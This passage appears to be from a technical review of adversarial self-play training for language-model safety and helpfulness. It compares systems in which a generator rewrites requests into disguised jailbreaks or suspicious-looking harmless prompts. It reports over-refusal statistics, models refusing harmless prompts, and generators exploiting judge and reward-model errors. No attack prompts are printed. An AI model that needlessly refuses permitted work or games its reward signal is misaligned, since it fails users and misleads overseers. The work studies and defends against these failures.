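| Full answer | −2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Vague but safe reply | 0 | 2 |

If all the training prompts are harmful, a model that always refuses earns the maximum reward. If half are harmless, a model that always refuses averages one point, while a model that tells the two kinds apart averages two. As in WildJailbreak, the harmless prompts work best when they look like the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request for a program that deletes government files and a similar request for a program that reads public files.

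Look-alikes are less useful if the model can't tell them from real attacks. Suppose a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful and the model must either answer fully or refuse. The expected reward is $2p$ for refusing and $2(1-p) - 2p = 2 - 4p$ for answering, so the reward for refusing is higher whenever $p$ is above one third, even if the prompt is probably harmless.

Over-refusal also takes different forms. The safe requests in XSTest contain alarming words, while WildJailbreak's harmless test prompts have the elaborate framing of a jailbreak. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on plain harmful requests without a generator. The model answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe requests but only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so a model that does well on one test can still over-refuse badly on the other.

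The reward table also gives a vague reply to a harmless prompt the same reward as an excellent one, so it does nothing to keep the model's answers good.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single model both generates prompts and answers them. To generate a prompt, it rewrites a plain request from WildJailbreak, either disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten prompt under different instructions. In each role it reasons before writing, and that reasoning is hidden from the other role.

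The generator's main reward is the negative of the answering model's, so the generator is rewarded when the answering model gives a harmful response or refuses needlessly. Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the reward model would judge all of the answering model's responses safe. The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium or that the responses would be helpful.

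To limit drift, the generator earns extra reward if WildGuard puts the rewritten prompt in the same category, harmful or harmless, as the original. The reward doesn't depend on keeping the same subject, which is required only by the generator's written instructions. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator against a fixed answering model, it kept producing prompts about disinformation campaigns, whatever the original request. GPT-4o classified 86% of its attacks under a single tactic. When both roles kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. As in *Active Attacks*, a changing target helped keep the attacks varied.

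The control model was trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, with no generator to rewrite them. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of generated attacks and continual updating, and can't separate the two. Self-play also used 50% more training samples than the control.

Liu and colleagues ran both methods with and without supervised training on 30,000 examples, which trained the model to imitate its own original responses to mostly ordinary requests. The table shows results for two Qwen2.5 models. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, and the win rate is the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval 2. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The IFEval score is loose prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts where the response follows every instruction, with some allowance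 for extra formatting.

| Training | 3B: attack success | 3B: win rate | 3B: IFEval | 14B: attack success | 14B: win rate | 14B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 21.1% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 36.9% | 80.4% |
| Fixed prompts | 68.1% | 13.3% | 43.8% | 51.4% | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Self-play | 51.0% | 14.3% | 44.1% | 27.2% | 21.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed prompts, supervised | 65.5% | 22.0% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 35.5% | 74.6% |
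| Self-play, supervised | 53.9% | 21.2% | 54.9% | 37.2% | 38.1% | 74.3% |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 31.6% | 19.1% | 62.0% | 30.8% | 37.7% | 79.9% |

Self-play gave better protection than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak, but not on every test. With supervised training, attacks from DAN, a separate collection of jailbreaks, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter models 10.6% of the time after self-play and 10.4% after training on fixed prompts. WildJailbreak also supplied the requests that the generator rewrote, which may have made it an easier test for self-play.

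Without supervised training, win rates fell sharply for both self-play and fixed prompts on both Qwen models. Adding supervised training restored them to roughly their original level but removed some of self-play's protection. With supervised training, self-play had a higher win rate than fixed prompts for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and for a Llama model with its safety training removed, but a lower one for the other three models. There is little evidence that generated attacks made the models more helpful than fixed prompts did.

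The smaller model's IFEval accuracy fell from 63.4% to 44.1% with self-play, and to 54.9% with self-play plus supervised training. Co-training was probably not the cause, because training on fixed prompts lowered accuracy just as much. The hidden reasoning seems more responsible, since accuracy was 62.0% after self-play without it. The models with hidden reasoning were trained to answer inside a special format, whereas IFEval used the ordinary chat format. When Wen and colleagues made their answering model use a reasoning format, its win rate also fell, from 33.2% to 30.8%, and the share of XSTest's safe requests that it answered fell from 94.5% to 70.0%.

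Removing the hidden reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, though. Without it, the standard Llama 3.1 model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after self-play with no supervised training, compared with 85.2% with hidden reasoning.

WildGuard supplied both the training reward and most of the safety scores, so some of the measured improvement could reflect its mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran attacks scored by other models. One was PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model, as measured by a separate classifier, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. WildGuard's mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

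### Two models with swapped goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which also trains the generator and answering model together, but as two separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as an answering model. The standard Llama generator also refused to write attacks, so they used one with its safety training removed, which was possible because the models were separate.

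AdvGame rewards the answering model for complying with harmless requests and for deflecting harmful ones. Deflecting means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information without the dangerous details. In one published example, a user asks where to find online vendors that sell alcohol to minors. The model explains its concerns and suggests other ways to research the marketplaces' policies. Under the judge's instructions, a plain refusal scores 3 to 5 out of 10 and a good deflection scores 8 to 10.

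The generator's goals are the same two, swapped. Let $D(y)$ measure how well response $y$ deflects and $C(y)$ how fully it complies.

| Original request | Answering model's reward | Generator's reward | Generator's reward if it were the negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $D(y)$ | $C(y)$ | $-D(y)$ |
| Harmless | $C(y)$ | $D(y)$ | $-C(y)$ |

The difference between using $-D(y)$ and $C(y)$ as the generator's reward for a harmful request matters when an attack makes the answering model produce gibberish. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 10 and gibberish gets 0 on each. With $-D(y)$, gibberish would earn 0, the highest possible reward, just as full compliance would. With $C(y)$, gibberish earns the lowest reward, so to earn a high one the generator has to make the answering model treat a harmful request as harmless.

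AdvGame also checks for drift more strictly than Self-RedTeam. A judge decides whether each rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of the original. Unfaithful prompts always lose to faithful ones, and the answering model never trains on the unfaithful prompts.

In practice, the judge compares responses instead of giving each a separate reward. The generator writes two versions of a request, and the answering model responds twice to each. The judge picks the better response to each version, and the answering model is trained on these preference pairs with DPO. The judge then compares the two winning responses to decide which version was the better attack, and the generator is trained on that pair of versions.

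Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged safety.

| Measure | Qwen original | Qwen Self-RedTeam | Qwen AdvGame | Llama original | Llama Self-RedTeam | Llama AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
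| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Safe requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

AdvGame improved Llama's safety and its scores on both tests of general helpfulness, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Qwen's Arena-Hard score also rose, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly. The safety gains held up against attacks that adapted to the trained models. One such attack, PAIR, succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original Qwen, 37.2% against the version trained with Self-RedTeam, and 7.2% against the version trained with AdvGame.

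However, the Llama model stopped answering about 30% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such prompts, so the helpfulness scores could rise while over-refusal got worse. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama generator was too weak to write enough deceptive but harmless prompts. They suggest adding more such prompts from other sources, but did not test this.

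One way to weigh attack success against over-refusal is to estimate how often a model would behave correctly on an even mix of WildJailbreak's harmful and harmless prompts, avoiding harm on the former and answering the latter. The original Llama 3.1 would be correct about 70% of the time and AdvGame's version about 82%. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that alternates between training an attacker and a defender. Attacks on its Llama 3 model succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the model answered just 11.2% of the harmless prompts, so it would be correct on about 56% of the mix, which is worse than the original Llama 3.1.

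AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam may be smaller than this comparison suggests. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Self-RedTeam themselves, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 16.8 points, compared with 3.3 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment. AdvGame also used far more computing power. It trained for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, whereas Liu and colleagues' runs took about two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type.

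### Which design choices made the difference

Paulus and colleagues changed parts of AdvGame one at a time for Qwen. One part is weight averaging, in which a smoothed average of each model's recent versions writes the training text. They also tried a version using GRPO with a separate score for each response.

| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 8.5% | 61.3 |
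| Generator trained only to use the right format | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| No weight averaging | 49.5% | 60.6 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 22.3% | 51.5 |

Weight averaging and pairwise judging mattered more for safety than training the generator to attack. The GRPO version kept both the separate models and the swapped goals, but its helpfulness score on Arena-Hard was still below the original model's 55.5 and about the same as Self-RedTeam's 52.2. Those two features are therefore not enough to explain why AdvGame was more helpful.

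*MAGIC* supports the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues trained the attacker and defender as separate models, using GRPO and directly opposed rewards, arguing that a single model playing both roles receives conflicting training signals. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was harder to attack than Self-RedTeam's, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 38.1% to 31.0%, compared with 42.5% for Self-RedTeam. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the two methods' win rates differed by only about one point.

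AdvGame's helpfulness more likely comes from the pairwise comparisons on harmless requests. In the Qwen experiments, a 32-billion-parameter judge picked the more compliant of two responses from a model less than a quarter of its size, which resembles ordinary preference training. Arena-Hard scores rose just as much when the generator didn't learn to attack, so the adaptive attacks probably didn't cause the gain. A control trained on ordinary requests with the same judge would help settle this, but AdvGame's experiments did not include one.

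Rewarding safe, helpful answers more than refusals may also help preserve usefulness. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models in turn: a generator, an answering model and an evaluator. The answering model gets −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a response that is safe and helpful. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, attack success on JailbreakBench, another safety test, fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. IFEval accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all three model sizes. However, IFEval doesn't test harmless requests that look like attacks, so this result provides little evidence about over-refusal.

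### Scoring attacks from the model's own preferences

A safety classifier or judge can make mistakes that a generator learns to exploit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, avoid using one during training. They start with a prompt from the red-teaming half of Anthropic's HH dataset, along with its preferred response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$. The generator writes eight more harmful versions of the prompt, and each version $x'$ gets the score

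$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x')}{\pi(y_c\mid x')} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x')}.$$

The first term increases as the current answering model $\pi$ gives more probability to the rejected response. The second term subtracts part of the same tendency in the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\alpha$ sets how much.

Suppose the current model gives the rejected response a log-probability of −40 and the preferred one −42, so the first log-ratio is 2. If the starting model gives them −41 and −42, the second log-ratio is 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the best value in the experiments, the score is $2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$. If another version of the prompt raises the two log-ratios to 5 and 4, its score is 4.2. The generator learns to favour higher-scoring versions by training on a preference pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.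 The answering model then trains with DPO on the highest-scoring version and the original two responses.

This method needs no judge during training, but it still relies on the labels in HH, which often mark a harmful response as the preferred one. Both responses also answer the original prompt, and the score does not measure whether they still suit the rewritten one. The score compares only these two responses, so it may miss a harmful reply that the model is more likely to write.

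Even so, the method made Mistral-7B much harder to attack. Plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks, succeeded 56.3% of the time before training, 32.5% after ordinary DPO on HH and 11.3% after Adversarial Preference Learning. The MT-Bench score fell only slightly, from 6.78 to 6.59. But the model refused 40.9% of XSTest's safe requests, up from 20.0% before training and compared with 29.3% after ordinary DPO. The training included no safe requests that resemble harmful ones to discourage such refusals. Both the benefits and the extra refusals were much smaller for a Llama 3 model that already had extensive safety training.

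GPT-4o, not human raters, compared the trained Mistral with the original for harmlessness. It preferred the trained model's responses 83.3% of the time, versus 71.7% for ordinary DPO. The test had only 60 prompts, so the difference is seven prompts. The judging instructions covered only harmlessness and safety, so GPT-4o could still prefer a needless refusal.

### Whether the generator has to keep learning

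Three of these systems included a version whose generator did not learn to attack during the game. The tests differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row. Attack success is measured on HarmBench's plain requests for Adversarial Preference Learning and on WildJailbreak for the other two. Helpfulness is measured by Arena-Hard for AdvGame and by a length-controlled win rate for the others.

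| System | Attack success, fixed generator | Attack success, learning generator | Helpfulness, fixed generator | Helpfulness, learning generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Preference Learning | 31.3% | 11.3% | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| AdvGame | 16.6% | 8.5% | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| MAGIC | 12.7% | 19.8% | 23.5 | 33.2 |

In Adversarial Preference Learning and AdvGame, a generator that kept learning made the answering model harder to attack than a fixed generator did, with little effect on helpfulness. In MAGIC, it made the answering model more helpful but easier to attack. One possible reason for the difference is that MAGIC's fixed generator was already strong, having trained on thousands of attacks that used 20 techniques. The fixed generators in the other two systems had no such training.

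Differences in over-refusal explain part of MAGIC's result. The answering model trained against the fixed generator answered 91.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, while the one trained against the learning generator answered 96.8%. On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the two would behave correctly 89.5% and 88.5% of the time, respectively. On these prompts, continuing to train the generator mostly changed how readily the model refused, without making it much better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

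## Prompts chosen by how much the model could improve

Outside safety, a generator that seeks the lowest scores may write prompts that no model could answer well. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes eva, a system designed to avoid this. The paper is a revised version of one that Google DeepMind researchers first released in 2024. Eva looks for prompts on which the answering model could do much better than it usually does, then trains the model on rewritten versions of them. The goal is general helpfulness, and the experiments include a comparison with an equal number of additional human prompts.

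### Regret and the reward gap

Regret is how much worse the answering model does on a prompt than the best possible model would. If $\pi$ is the answering model and $\pi^{*}$ the best possible one, then

$$\text{Regret}(x,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{*}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Regret is low for impossible requests, because even the best possible model does badly on them, and for easy requests, because the current model already does well. In theory, eva is a game in which the generator searches for high-regret prompts and the answering model learns to reduce its regret. At equilibrium, no other model would have a lower maximum regret across prompts. Ye and colleagues contrast this with Zheng and colleagues' game, in which the generator searches for prompts that lead to low reward. Earlier research had found that this objective could produce unsolvable tasks.

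Nobody can observe regret directly, since that would require having the best possible model. Ye and colleagues estimate it by sampling several responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the current model and taking the reward gap:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i).$$

The best sampled response is a proxy for what a better model could do. When the prompts change during training, eva subtracts the average reward, rather than the lowest, from the best response's reward.

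Here are two prompts with three sampled responses each.

| Prompt | Rewards | Average | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

A generator that selects for low reward picks A, and one that selects for a large gap picks B. eva samples prompts with probability proportional to the gap, so it would draw B about seven times as often as A.

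B is also more useful for DPO, which trains on the best and worst responses. DPO uses only the label for which response is better, not the size of the difference, so it would initially give A's pair as much weight as B's. But if these rewards were Bradley-Terry scores, raters would agree with the label on B's pair 67% of the time and with the label on A's pair only 52% of the time.

Ye and colleagues give a further argument from the mathematics behind DPO. The model that best balances reward against drift satisfies

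$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the worst response's reward from the best one's cancels $Z(x)$, so the gap equals $\beta$ times the shift in relative log-probability that the ideal model would make between the two responses. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in their DPO experiments, that shift is 14 for B and 2 for A. They hypothesise that training is more efficient on prompts that call for larger shifts.

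However, the gap can be a poor estimate of regret. If a perfect answer to either prompt would earn 0.95, the true regret is 0.80 for A and 0.42 for B, so choosing by true regret would favor A. A's gap is small because the model never produced a good answer to it. The gap therefore measures how inconsistent the model is more than how far it falls short. That may still be the right thing to measure, because preference training mostly works by making the model's better responses more likely. But using the gap means that eva tends to pass over tasks the model can't yet do at all.

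Errors in the reward model also create gaps. If six responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap will average about 0.13. A reward model that overrates headings will produce a large gap whenever only some of the responses have headings. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't remove these errors.

### From a large gap to a new prompt

The main experiments start with Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. Ye and colleagues first gave it an ordinary round of DPO on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. eva then builds the prompts for the next round:

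1. The model writes six responses to each of the 10,000 prompts, and ArmoRM-8B, a reward model that stays fixed throughout, scores them.
2. eva draws a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with large gaps.
3. A language model rewrites each of these four times. Some rewrites add constraints, specific details or steps of reasoning, while others move to a new but related subject.
4. eva combines the rewritten prompts with some of the originals, in a ratio of four to one.
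5. The answering model writes six responses to each prompt in the new set, and DPO trains it on the best and worst of them.

In one published example, the original prompt is a request for the code of a distributed transaction manager, which coordinates changes across several databases. The second rewrite adds explanatory comments and unit tests to the request. By the fourth, the programming language has changed and the task is to design a system for managing microservices.

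This procedure is much simpler than the game that motivates it. Ye and colleagues don't train the generator, and in this version they don't check that the rewritten prompts have large gaps before training on them. They assume that variations of a useful prompt will also be useful. The guarantee about worst-case regret applies only at equilibrium, and nothing shows that the procedure reaches equilibrium.

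In a second version, which Ye and colleagues call online, the prompts change after every training step. Each step uses eight prompts, and eva rewrites the four with the largest gaps four times each. It puts the rewritten prompts in a store that holds up to 3,200. Once the store is full, half of each batch comes from it. When the original prompts run out, the whole batch comes from the store.

### Generated prompts against new human ones

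For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained the same first-round model on another 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They call these human prompts, although language models wrote some of them. This second round and the one on generated prompts had the same starting model, number of prompts, training method and reward model, which makes this the most closely matched test of generated prompts for general helpfulness so far. The researchers repeated the comparison with three alternatives to DPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the results.

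| Training method | Arena-Hard, first round | Arena-Hard, then eva | Arena-Hard, then human prompts | AlpacaEval 2, first round | AlpacaEval 2, then eva | AlpacaEval 2, then human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 55.01% | 55.35% | 55.74% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% | 51.58% | 51.86% | 51.78% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% | 54.29% | 55.85% | 54.40% |
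| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% | 52.17% | 54.39% | 54.00% |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. With DPO, eva raised the Arena-Hard score by 8.5 points, and the new human prompts raised it by 8.2. The difference is about one or two of the benchmark's 500 prompts. Nearly all of eva's gain therefore came from a second round of training on new prompts, whatever their source.

With the other three methods, eva's lead over human prompts was larger, especially with SimPO, and it averaged 2.7 points across all four. A tie would not show that generated prompts are better, but it would still be useful to a developer, since eva needed no new human prompts.

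Part of the Arena-Hard gain may also come from longer answers. After the eva round with DPO, responses to Arena-Hard were about 13% longer than after the first round. On AlpacaEval 2, the ordinary win rate rose from 51.68% to 55.53%, but the length-controlled rate rose by only a third of a point. The Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length. Training on new human prompts also lengthened responses by about 10%, so length distorts the improvement over the first round more than it distorts the comparison between the two sources of prompts.

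The online results are stronger. The table shows them for RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. All eva runs began with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

| Prompts | Total used in training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 10,000 | 52.6% | 54.23% |
| eva | 10,000 | 57.3% | 55.02% |
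| eva | 20,000 | 60.5% | 57.10% |
| eva | 30,000 | 62.4% | 61.04% |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 62.7% | 62.91% |

With 10,000 training prompts in total, a model trained on eva's mixture of original and rewritten prompts scored 4.7 points higher on Arena-Hard than one trained on UltraFeedback prompts alone. With an online form of DPO, the lead was 2.9 points. Length-controlled win rates again differed by less than a point with this many prompts.

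On Arena-Hard, eva with 30,000 prompts nearly matched ordinary training with 60,000, though it stayed almost two points behind on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate rose by nearly seven points between the smallest ordinary run and the largest eva run, so longer answers probably don't explain the improvement. More training might explain it, and Ye and colleagues report no run on 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts that would test this. The comparison does show that a developer with only 10,000 prompts can get most of the benefit of having 60,000.

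The share of rewritten prompts in each batch made little difference. In the longest eva runs, shares of 25%, 50% and 75% led to Arena-Hard scores of 61.3%, 62.4% and 62.0%. None of these runs used rewritten prompts alone from the start, so they don't test whether ordinary prompts are necessary, as they seemed to be in question answering.

### Low reward was a poor target

Ye and colleagues tested the reward gap as a way to choose which prompts to rewrite by repeating the second DPO round with other selection methods.

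| How eva chose prompts | Rewritten? | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | – | 51.6% |
| Favouring small gaps | Yes | 52.3% |
| Favouring high variance in reward | Yes | 54.8% |
| Favouring large gaps | No | 55.3% |
| Favouring low average reward | Yes | 56.7% |
| At random | Yes | 57.5% |
| Favouring high average reward | Yes | 58.5% |
| Favouring large gaps | Yes | 60.1% |

Favouring low average reward is the most plainly adversarial of these strategies, since it seeks out the prompts the model handles worst. It scored slightly below random choice, while favouring high average reward scored slightly above. Low reward trailed random choice by only four test prompts, so it may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Xiao and colleagues also found no advantage in training on the hardest prompts in an existing collection.

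Favouring prompts with small gaps removed nearly all the benefit of the second round. Small gaps occur on prompts the model already answers well and on prompts it can't answer, and in both cases the label on the preference pair may be mostly noise. The model still trained on a full set of prompts, so the number of prompts alone did not produce the gains elsewhere in the table.

"Adversarial" therefore describes eva only loosely. It selects prompts that the model answers well on some attempts and badly on others, though these overlap with prompts that score low on average. When Ye and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback prompts by subject, the subject with the lowest average reward also had the largest average gap between attempts. Low reward may be a reasonable guide to which subjects need work, even though it worked poorly for choosing individual prompts.

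Rewriting seems to matter at least as much as selection. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts scored 57.5%, compared with 55.3% for selecting prompts with large gaps and not rewriting them. However, the runs without rewriting used only the selected subset, and the model had already trained on those prompts in the first round. Some of the apparent benefit of rewriting could come from having more prompts, or new ones.

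Ye and colleagues also tried four ways of rewriting prompts. The scores ranged from 57.2% to 60.6%, a wider spread than the 2.6 points between selecting prompts at random and selecting those with large gaps. The highest score came from asking for more complex prompts, and the lowest from asking for varied prompts of similar length. Added difficulty may therefore help when the original prompts are ones the model can sometimes answer well. The instructions for the online version limit the difficulty by asking for a prompt that is harder for language models but still reasonable and answerable by people. A search for low reward has no such limit.

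### How much the scores vary between runs

Ye and colleagues report a single random seed and no error bars, so it is unclear how much scores could vary by chance. The ablations give conflicting hints about this. The researchers tested three versions of the gap: best minus worst, best minus average, and best minus second best. All three scored 60.0% or 60.1%, which suggests that repeated runs would give similar results.

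The result for variance suggests the opposite. If six rewards have a gap of $g$, their variance must lie between $g^2/12$ and $g^2/4$, so a prompt with a much larger gap always has a larger variance. In the example above, choosing by variance would favour B over A by about 49 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Choosing by variance therefore mostly favours large gaps more strongly, yet it scored 5.3 points lower. Favouring them too strongly doesn't explain this, because rewriting only the prompts with the largest gaps scored 59.5%. Ye and colleagues say that variance and the gap are only weakly correlated in their data, which is hard to reconcile with these limits if both come from the same six responses. Unless the calculations differed, chance may account for several points of the difference.

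The control runs were erratic too. When each round used 20,000 prompts instead of 10,000, new human prompts reduced the Arena-Hard score from 53.2% to 47.0%, and a third round left it at 46.8%. eva scored 59.5% after its first round at this size, 12.5 points more than the human prompts, compared with a lead of 0.3 points in the main experiment. The prompts themselves are unlikely to explain why a second batch of ordinary prompts was very helpful at one size and harmful at double that size. Ye and colleagues say they had no time to search training settings extensively, and the settings may have suited the smaller rounds better.

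Further rounds of eva brought smaller gains. With 10,000 prompts per round, its score rose from 60.1% to 62.0% and then to 62.2%, while a third round with human prompts reached 61.2%. Ye and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the prompts become too hard for the model to answer well. In support of this, the first eva result rose from 60.1% to 61.9% when the model improved its best response before training on it.

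Across the starting model and the 15 models trained with rounds of 10,000, 20,000 or 60,000 prompts, the correlation between average response length and Arena-Hard score is about 0.93. Better training could have made answers both longer and better, and the model with the longest answers scored only 59.5%. But even in the failed human-prompt runs, responses became shorter as scores fell.

### What nobody checked with people

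No human rated any of the responses in the main experiments or the appendix. The appendix includes some responses with GPT-4's grades from MT-Bench, where eva raised the average score from 8.66 to 8.90, while new human prompts left it at 8.64. Some of the improvements are real. In one question, a number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and the model must find the remainder when twice the number is divided by 4. It answered 2 before the eva round and gave the correct answer, 0, after it.

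In another example, the judge, GPT-4, scored inconsistently. The question asks for a function that finds the median of two sorted lists in time proportional to their length. Both versions of the model wrote almost identical code that runs faster than that. GPT-4 gave the earlier version 8 out of 10, with the criticism that it had not addressed the requested running time, and gave the eva version 10 with no criticism. A difference like this counts as an improvement in the average score, though people comparing the two programs would see hardly any improvement.

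Over three rounds, eva's training sets also shifted towards mathematics and coding, and their complexity, as rated by a Gemini model, rose from 2.90 out of 5 for the original prompts to 3.98. Arena-Hard's developers selected its prompts for qualities such as specificity and the need for problem-solving, and eva's rewriting adds similar qualities. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may therefore come from training on prompts that resemble the test. That would also help explain why the same models improved so little on AlpacaEval 2, which has more ordinary instructions. Whether the shift is good for users depends on how many of them ask technical questions.

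The extra mathematics brought no clear improvement on tests with correct answers. After the eva round with DPO, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 24.3%, compared with 24.6% before it. These scores are surprisingly low for Gemma-2-9B, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their format. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on TruthfulQA and rose by 0.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ye and colleagues fairly present these results as evidence that eva does not harm other abilities, but the results do not independently support the large gain on Arena-Hard.

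All the experiments treat the reward model as correct. Its scores determine which prompts have large gaps and which response is preferred, so one scoring error can both cause a prompt to be selected and train the model toward the worse response. Replacing ArmoRM with a reward model more than three times its size raised the length-controlled win rate from 55.35% to 56.12% and the Arena-Hard score by 0.2 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that eva gains more from better reward models, but they did not run ordinary DPO with the larger reward model, so the small improvement could come entirely from better preference labels rather than from the choice of prompts.

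Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten prompts can become unlike anything the reward model was trained on, and suggest updating the reward model as the prompts change. Without those updates, its scores are likely to be least reliable on the newest and most unusual prompts, where eva depends on them most.

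## Prompt generators that start without any human prompts

eva rewrites an existing collection of prompts. Three later systems, Language Self-Play, G-Zero and J-Zero, have a language model write every training prompt from scratch. The supply of prompts is then unlimited, but nothing ties the prompts to what people actually ask, and any information about what people prefer has to come from the training signal.

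### One model in two roles

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a single model, Llama 3.2 3B, to both write prompts and answer them. The model writes prompts when given a special instruction. It then answers each prompt several times, and a reward model scores the answers.

The generator's reward for a prompt $x$ is $-V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the average score of the answers to $x$. Each answer's training weight is its own score minus $V(x)$, much as in GRPO. Suppose three prompts have average scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The generator's training weights are then 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so it learns to write more prompts like the first, which had the worst answers. Rewarding the generator for low scores in this way is the plain low-reward objective that eva was designed to avoid.

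In a second version, a frozen copy of the starting model also gives a quality score of up to seven points, two for a clear request and five for a response that is understandable, complete and well written. This score is added to the rewards of both roles, so the generator's reward becomes $V_Q(x) - V(x)$, where $V_Q(x)$ is the average quality score. A garbled prompt no longer earns a high reward, because its quality score is low too.

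However, the new reward is highest where the two scores disagree. The generator therefore gets a high reward for a clear prompt with good answers that the reward model underrates, or for one with poor answers that the frozen copy overrates. This means the generator is rewarded for finding scoring errors as well as weaknesses in the answering model.

Kuba and colleagues compared both versions with GRPO training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, using the same reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's responses to those of the original Llama on AlpacaEval. In the second experiment, self-play started from the model already trained on Alpaca.

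| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the Alpaca-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca prompts | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
| Self-play | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

A win rate of 40% is an improvement here because ties don't count as wins. Kuba and colleagues state that the original model wins, ties and loses against itself equally often, which puts its win rate at about 33%. All three methods therefore gained about seven points. They also did about equally well, since the difference between 40.9% and 40.1% is only six or seven of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

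The gain over the original model is harder to interpret because Kuba and colleagues report wins but not losses. Training makes a model's responses less like the original's, which could turn ties into equal numbers of extra wins and losses. The win rate would then rise even if the responses were no better overall.

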